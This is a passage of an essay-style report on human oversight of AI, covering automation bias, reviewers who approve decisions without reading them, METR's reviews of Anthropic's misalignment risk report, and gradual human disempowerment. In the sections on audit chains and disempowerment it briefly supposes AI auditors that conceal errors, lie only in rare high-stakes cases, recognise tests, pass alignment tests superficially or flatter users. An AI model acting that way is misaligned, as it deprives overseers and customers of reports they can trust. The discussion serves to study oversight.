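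Citizens also tend to prefer human judges, but perhaps for reasons that AI could overcome. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants rated the human judges as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. Some proceedings with an AI judge seemed as fair as some with a human one. The gap also came largely from a belief that human judges were more accurate and thorough, so the preference could fade if people come to believe that AI makes fewer mistakes.

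The insurer's customers' preferences matter more for appeals than for audits. A customer whose claim the company has refused may want to explain her case to a person, but she never meets the auditor and has little reason to care whether a person or an AI chooses which files to check.

### Whether the person adds anything

Reserving a post for a person improves decisions only if the person and the AI system do better together than the AI system would alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people using AI 69 percent. The people using AI sometimes overruled it when it was correct.

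The result was different where people started out ahead. In a test of classifying bird pictures, people were right 81 percent of the time, AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who are better at a task are apparently also better at telling when to trust the AI. A human auditor whose AI counterpart outperforms her from the first day would therefore probably be worse at telling when to trust it.

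The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Other ways of dividing the work may do better. But more capable AI doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had no special training in using the model, and such training might have narrowed the gap.

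Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that a well-designed division of work between people and AI can succeed. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI estimated the risk in each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual two radiologists without it, and had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, although this difference was not statistically significant.

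The trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but no group of women had their images read by AI alone, so it can't show whether adding a radiologist improves on AI alone. An earlier Stockholm study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to testing this. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women, and the study compared how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found.

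| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

AI alone did nearly as well as two radiologists, but the AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, and adding a second radiologist led to 8 more. The radiologists helped because their errors differed from the AI's, so they noticed some cancers it missed. "AI alone" is slightly misleading, since radiologists discussed every suspicious image before calling a woman back. The AI dates from around 2021, and a better system would leave fewer cancers for people to find.

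The number of jobs can fall even when people stay in the process. In the Swedish trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to interim results cited by the medical news site ecancer in January 2026. At that rate, reading that used to take a clinic 100 hours a week would take 56.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Many human overseers have far less time than radiologists. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed refusals of claims in batches, after software flagged treatments that didn't match an approved list of diagnoses. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim. Cigna called the report incomplete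 and said the process helped it pay doctors faster for routine care.

The software was simple and nothing like today's AI, but the case shows that a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee a review. The doctors were qualified and had the authority to disagree, but they could not have read a file in 1.2 seconds, and the company saved money if they signed without reading.

Reviewers who do look can still follow the machine too readily. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy dropped from 82 to about 45 percent.

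In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and objected that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong or biased. He also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt bad algorithms, because a human overseer looks like a safeguard and gives officials someone to blame. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

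His criticism only partly applies to Article 14. The article names automation bias and requires companies to design for it, which many older rules did not. But overseers who are aware of a bias can still be affected by it, and the article sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors they must catch.

### An outside audit of Anthropic

The case for human auditors is stronger where there are no known correct answers to check an auditor's work against, as in judging whether an AI company's models are dangerous. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In one section of the report, Claude, the company's own AI, reviews the argument. Anthropic also had it reviewed by people at METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

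In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability is the main reason for thinking the models are safe, that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

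The reviewers read a fuller version of the report than the public could. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside reviewers are most useful for findings like this, because nobody outside the company could have reached it from the published text and the company had little reason to publicize it.

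Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish that the models were aligned, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They described their review as fairly lightweight because they worked only from the report and could not inspect the models or question staff at length. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

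METR got much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The greater access also came with more secrecy. According to the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

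In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR isn't independent enough to do this job. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR also discloses that some of its employees have close friends at AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts staff from some of those companies. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR's blunt October review suggests that these ties didn't prevent criticism, but Anthropic could still withdraw METR's authority. Amodei's proposal would address this problem if the law gave outside evaluators a right of access that companies couldn't revoke.

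A different objection is that nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. An audit needs a standard, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Models may do well on alignment tests only because they learned to pass those tests in training. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". METR provided something closer to an expert opinion, and who the experts are matters more for an opinion than for a calculation anyone can repeat.

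### The value of a reserved post

Avoiding conflicts of interest is a good reason to want people in this job. A handful of companies make the strongest AI systems, and an AI auditor would probably come from one of them. If METR had relied on Claude to judge Anthropic's report, Anthropic would have built its own reviewer. Using a competitor's model would avoid this conflict, though not the errors that models share. People can have conflicts of interest too, but they have long experience of finding and managing them, through rules like those for accountants.

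A reserved post may also preserve skills that people would need if the AI failed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for signs of lost skill at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4 percent. AI may not explain the whole drop, because the patients and the workload may also have changed. These doctors still performed every examination themselves, and an auditor who only confirms an AI system's findings gets even less practice. To keep her skills up, she would probably need to judge some files without its help.

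The main argument against reserving posts for people is that it can make decisions worse. If an AI auditor is right 98 percent of the time and a person who can overrule it is right 90 percent of the time, she may leave customers worse off. Requiring a person for every decision also costs the most in fast-growing work, where AI is most useful. For routine claims, the evidence favors letting AI decide and giving people the kinds of cases where they still catch something it misses.

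An employer or regulator can test whether an overseer's job exists in name only by planting errors for the overseer to find. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether staff are paying attention. The insurer could similarly add 100 wrong decisions a month to its auditor's files. Finding 70 of them would show that she is doing the job, while finding only 3 would show that she is just signing off. None of the laws above requires such a test for human overseers, though it would do more to make oversight real than requiring a second signature.

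The posts most worth reserving for people are those where a few of them can decide what counts as an error, hear appeals, judge the evidence on dangerous systems and order a system to stop. They need enough time, access and job security to say no. An insurer might need a dozen such people and an AI company a few dozen, with more at the regulator. A rule reserving these posts could preserve some human control, but it would replace only a small part of the work that the claims clerks lost. It would also have to apply to every company in the market, because an insurer that employs a dozen people who slow its agents down has higher costs than one that employs none.

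## What happens to human influence when oversight needs no people

When an insurer replaces its last human auditor with an AI system, it saves her salary but loses someone who could refuse to approve a bad decision or report it to a regulator. If most companies and governments did the same, people would have fewer ways to earn a living and to find out what those organizations were doing. Some researchers think humanity could eventually lose control over its own future this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

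*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Gradual disempowerment is their term for the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as these stop needing human participation.

### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have mostly given people what they wanted because they needed people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because she earns money, and she earns money because somebody needs her work. Governments need workers to tax, clerks to run offices and soldiers to follow orders, which gives them a reason to build schools and not to treat the public too badly.

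People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these controls matter less than institutions' need for people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI supplies the labor and the thinking, the need for people disappears, and their explicit controls weaken too. A strike can't stop a company that doesn't need the strikers. A boycott does little damage if the boycotters have little money. Elections may continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, so voters would be electing people who can't assess the laws they sign.

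The losses then reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that would protect them, and weaker rules let it replace more workers. Culture might not correct this. In the past, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas however much they harmed people. If people also get most of their news through AI, they may find it harder to agree on what is happening to them.

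In the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the more extreme one, people struggle to afford food and housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an existential catastrophe if people could never regain their influence.

The claim about the past is convincing as a partial explanation, but institutions have had other reasons to treat people well. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about incentives, but also credits the moral changes that followed the Enlightenment and the growth in wealth that made helping the poor affordable. AI would probably add to that wealth. It is much harder to judge whether the moral commitments would last without the incentives, because for the past two centuries both have mostly encouraged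 institutions to treat people well.

### The pressure to drop human oversight

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human oversight would work as a safeguard, because AI labor will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that give AI more control.

The strength of this pressure depends on the kind of oversight. Suppose an insurer has a million customers who each pay $1,000 a year. It employs a dozen people, at $100,000 a year each, to set standards for its AI agents, hear difficult appeals and stop the agents if necessary. These employees cost $1.2 million a year, so a competitor without them could charge each customer $1.20 less, but hardly anyone would switch insurers for that.

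The pressure is far stronger when there are many decisions and each is worth little. If an AI agent answers a customer's question for 5 cents, and a person earning $50 an hour spends a minute approving the answer, the cost rises to 88 cents. In stock trading, a one-minute delay could make the decision useless.

Overseers who do their job also cost a company more than their salaries. If the insurer's dozen overseers forbid a practice that would have earned $20 million, the insurer forgoes the equivalent of 2 percent of its revenue. A competitor whose overseers never refuse anything avoids that cost, whether those overseers are people or AI systems. Competition therefore threatens overseers' authority to refuse, even when people keep the jobs.

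Human oversight can also shrink without competition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes in a long task. It recommends requiring human decisions at chosen points, based on how risky and reversible an action is, and requiring fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. This advice is sensible, but if AI keeps improving, a company that follows it in good faith will ask people for fewer approvals every year without ever deciding to end human oversight.

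Earlier machines replaced workers but not the people who inspected the machines' owners. When power looms were replacing Britain's hand-weavers, Parliament could still appoint people to inspect the mills, as it did in 1833. An AI auditor replaces someone who is both a worker and an inspector. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of a "human in the loop" to several fields, where that person has different roles. In aviation, the person prevents accidents; in debates about autonomous weapons, they authorize serious actions; and in machine learning, they provide training data. Replacing them can remove their income, a chance to prevent harm, and a point at which somebody has to give permission.

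Human overseers can also do things outside their job description, such as resigning in protest or talking to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Even a dictator needs enough people willing to staff the security forces. An insurer's audit department is a much smaller check on power, but it also depends on people who can refuse to cooperate.

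None of this has yet led to a measured loss of human influence. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies that found employees were moving into supervisory roles. How reassuring this is depends on what the new supervisors have the power to do.

### Losing a job, an income or authority

A person can have a job, an income or authority without the other two. People tend to discuss all three as one loss because someone who loses a job often loses an income and some authority too.

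| Person | Job | Income | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder who doesn't work | No | Dividends | Votes at company meetings, in proportion to her shares |
| Retired voter | No | A state pension | One vote in elections |
| Reviewer who may not refuse | Yes | A salary | None |
| Juror | No | A small allowance at most | A share in the verdict |

A shareholder with 51 percent of a company can replace its managers. Someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund may receive a useful income but has almost no say. So if ownership replaced wages for everyone, people could all have enough to live on while a few large owners made the decisions.

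Retired voters are good evidence that people can keep political influence without working. Democratic governments find it very hard to cut pensions, even though pensioners can hardly go on strike. But today's pensioners live in countries where other people still pay taxes on wages, staff the government and serve in the army. Their experience doesn't show what would happen if a whole population were in their position.

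The reviewer keeps her job and salary but has no influence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for real human control. The system has to respond to a person's reasons, and its behavior has to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The reviewer meets neither. Even permission to refuse might not be enough. The book describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions from case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because people followed it.

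Employment figures can overstate human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still have jobs doing it.

Jury service gives people authority, though it isn't a job. This example is encouraging because a society could likewise require people to take part in important decisions even if no employer needed them. For instance, a panel of citizens could hear appeals against decisions made by an insurer's AI, but somebody would have to give the panel the power to overrule the company.

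In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone thinks people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have given too little attention to jobs, because losing most human work could lead to people losing control. In her view, a universal basic income would give people money to live on, but not power in a society that didn't need their work. She suggests asking whether some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure should stay with people for the sake of humanity as a whole. By that standard, a job matters because of the authority that comes with it, so a regulator who can shut down a dangerous system would matter more than a thousand reviewers who can't refuse anything.

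Authority can also become a formality. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could similarly keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The paper calls disempowerment permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A useful test for any decision to hand work to AI is therefore whether people could take the work back.

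### Auditors that are better than people and faithful to them

Suppose the insurer's owners don't want their agents to refuse valid claims on technicalities, but the agents do so 1,000 times a year. Human auditors find 300 of these refusals, while an AI auditor finds 950 and reports them honestly. With the AI auditor, fewer people work in oversight, but the owners have more influence because the company's actions are closer to what they decided.

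Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, defends this kind of delegation in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He is clearly right in the example, because an owner who insisted on human auditors would get less of what she wanted, and 650 more customers would go without money they were owed.

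If the owners want to pay as little as the law allows, an equally faithful AI auditor would find every claim the company could lawfully refuse. A human auditor might have let some of those claims through out of sympathy, or warned a regulator about the policy. Customers would have had no formal authority over her, but they would have benefited from her discretion. Using an AI auditor instead therefore gives the owners more influence and customers less.

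Who gains influence therefore depends on whom the AI is faithful to. Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, argues that the most capable systems will probably come from powerful companies and governments, so it would be strange to assume that they will represent each ordinary person. The insurer's customers would gain from faithful AI auditors if a regulator or a consumer group also had one, with a legal right to inspect the company's files.

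Even the owners might lose some influence over time. If human auditors get no practice, in ten years the owners may have nobody who understands claims well enough to question the AI auditor. They could still switch it off, but they might not know what to do next.

### Where the chain of checkers ends

The owners also need to know that the auditor is as faithful as it seems. They could ask a second AI system to check it, and a third to check the second, but nobody would have checked the last one. The systems might also share blind spots.

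*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) offers a way to end the chain by distinguishing between applying a standard and having the authority to set it. Machines can do the checking once somebody has validated them, but the standard's authority ultimately comes from people or institutions. Mathematicians divided the work this way in November 2026, when programs checked every step of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and people checked that it proved the right statement. For the insurer, a program might confirm that each payment is within the policy's limits, but only people can decide whether the company should refuse claims on technicalities.

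This conclusion applies to AI systems that serve human purposes, which is the paper's starting assumption. It explains what human authority requires but gives companies no new reason to preserve that authority. A company could let its AI systems revise their own standards, and there would then be no person at the end of the chain. The systems might even work well, but nobody could say whose purposes they served.

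A human check at the end of the chain need not take much time. Suppose the AI auditor conceals an error in 1 percent of the files it approves. Someone who examines 300 of those files, chosen at random after the auditor has finished, has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one with a concealed error:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At half an hour per file, this takes 150 hours, or about a month's work for one person. As with the insurer's weekly sample, the time needed would hardly rise as the AI did more work.

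The calculation assumes that she recognizes a concealed error when she sees one. If the auditor is better than she is, she might recognize only one in five and would then need to examine about 1,500 files for the same chance of success. Random samples are also very unlikely to catch rare failures. An auditor could be honest about every routine claim and lie only in the one lawsuit that threatened the company. To detect this, testers would have to simulate such a lawsuit, and the auditor might realize it was a test.

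So the chain can end with a person at a reasonable cost, at least for common failures. For rare and serious failures, that person may have the authority to reject the auditor but no reliable way to know when she should.

### Living on ownership or redistribution

Davidson's main objection is economic. If people own the AI systems, he argues, they receive the income those systems earn and can spend it on what they want. Even if AI systems earned their own wages, governments could tax them heavily and distribute the money to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, also points out that the returns from automating human labor will have to go somewhere. They could go to human owners.

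Davidson accepts that these owners might be a small fraction of humanity. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment lead to extreme concentration of power among people or depend on misaligned AI. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. Whether a few billionaires or no people at all are in charge may make little difference to someone who owns nothing, but it affects the remedy. If the danger is concentrated power, spreading ownership and control of AI is more useful than keeping people in jobs that AI does better.

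Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income has less need for those citizens to be productive and cooperative than one that depends on their taxes, and it can threaten to stop the payments. Ownership may not be a lasting protection either. They cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

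Drago and Laine call this change in incentives the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals gains little by educating its people. If AI generated most of the revenue, governments and companies would have the same reason to neglect people. Drago and Laine argue that this applies even to jobs everyone prefers a person to do. Most parents will still want human teachers, they say, but nobody will have a financial incentive to fund the schools. An insurer's customers could likewise prefer a human to hear their appeals but have no way to make anyone pay for one.

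The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear losing power. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

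*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates its case by including Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. But it reasonably recommends that governments tax AI and redistribute the money before they lose their incentive to do so.

Norway suggests that a state that doesn't need workers can still answer to voters. Drago and Laine cite further evidence from Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse, though they think few countries could copy Norway.

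Oil states are an imperfect guide because they still need people to run ministries and serve in the police. AI could replace these people too, and it could help a government detect a revolt before it began. Oman's rulers had reason to fear their subjects, but a ruler with automated security forces might not. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson gives a related warning that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations.

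### An AI representative for every citizen

AI might also help the people it would otherwise displace. If the insurer refuses a customer's claim, she could have her own AI system read the policy, find the mistake and argue her appeal. Most people cannot afford a lawyer for a $900 claim, so this could give them influence they have never had.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI representatives for individuals. But in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that they won't be enough, because companies and governments will have representatives too. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but its lawyers are human too, and she can sometimes outwit them. In future, her cheap AI model might face the company's best one, running on far more compute. The company's AI systems could also share information and follow a single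 strategy, while those of a million customers would each pursue a different person's interests.

Kulveit admits that nobody knows how much a difference in AI capability matters in a negotiation. It may matter little in a simple appeal, where the policy either covers the damage or doesn't, but it could matter a great deal in a contest over how to write the insurance laws. He concludes that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. A reader of the essay suggested that the government could give every citizen an equally powerful representative in a kind of giant parliament. This would remove the inequality between representatives but make people depend even more on the state that ran the system.

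Davidson is more hopeful because he expects truthful AI to warn people, including presidents and chief executives, that they are losing control. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so their leaders should be able to agree on a response. But he also describes a future in which this fails because companies sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down distant risks. Most people come to prefer these systems, and a shrinking minority keeps using truthful ones. People who choose an AI auditor that tells them what they want to hear can't rely on it to protect them.

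### Whether people would resist

The sociological objection is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating technology as the main force in history and people as spectators. In these accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society moves toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies provoked political movements, conflicts and changes of direction, and Jedlička expects AI to do the same, perhaps before it is advanced enough to cause the harms people fear.

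This is a fair criticism of the idea that current trends will continue. But Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI and better democratic processes, so they don't consider the outcome inevitable. Jedlička's argument also doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Social conflict could slow the automation of oversight, or lead a frightened government to automate its police sooner.

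Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, possibly with AI's help. That is true as long as they can still see the problem and act on it. Human auditors and inspectors would be among the first to see it, which is a reason to keep some of them even when AI appears to do their work well.

Park and Tegmark use a mathematical model to explain why resistance might fail even if most people would benefit from it. Two movements, one for replacing people with AI and one against it, fight a series of contests. The opponents of replacement are divided into m groups and its supporters into n groups. If the supporters are s times as strong overall, the opponents' chance of winning each contest is:

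p = 1 / (1 + s × m / n)

If the supporters are twice as strong as the opponents and divided into ten groups, the opponents' chance of winning overall in the model is 80 percent if they are united, 33 percent if they are divided into five groups, and only 0.1 percent if they are divided into ten. These numbers depend heavily on the supporters being divided, since the opponents' chance is 33 percent when both sides are united. The model is too simple to predict a real political conflict, but it shows how much a weaker side can lose by splitting.

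Park and Tegmark think the important split is between people whose work AI has already taken and people who expect to keep theirs. For example, in 2022 some digital artists wanted to act against AI image generators while others thought the threat was exaggerated, and within a year the generators had improved enormously. The insurer's claims clerks and its human auditor could divide the same way. When the clerks lose their jobs, the insurer has just hired the auditor to check the AI that replaced them, so she has little reason to join their protest. By the time the insurer replaces her too, the clerks no longer work there.
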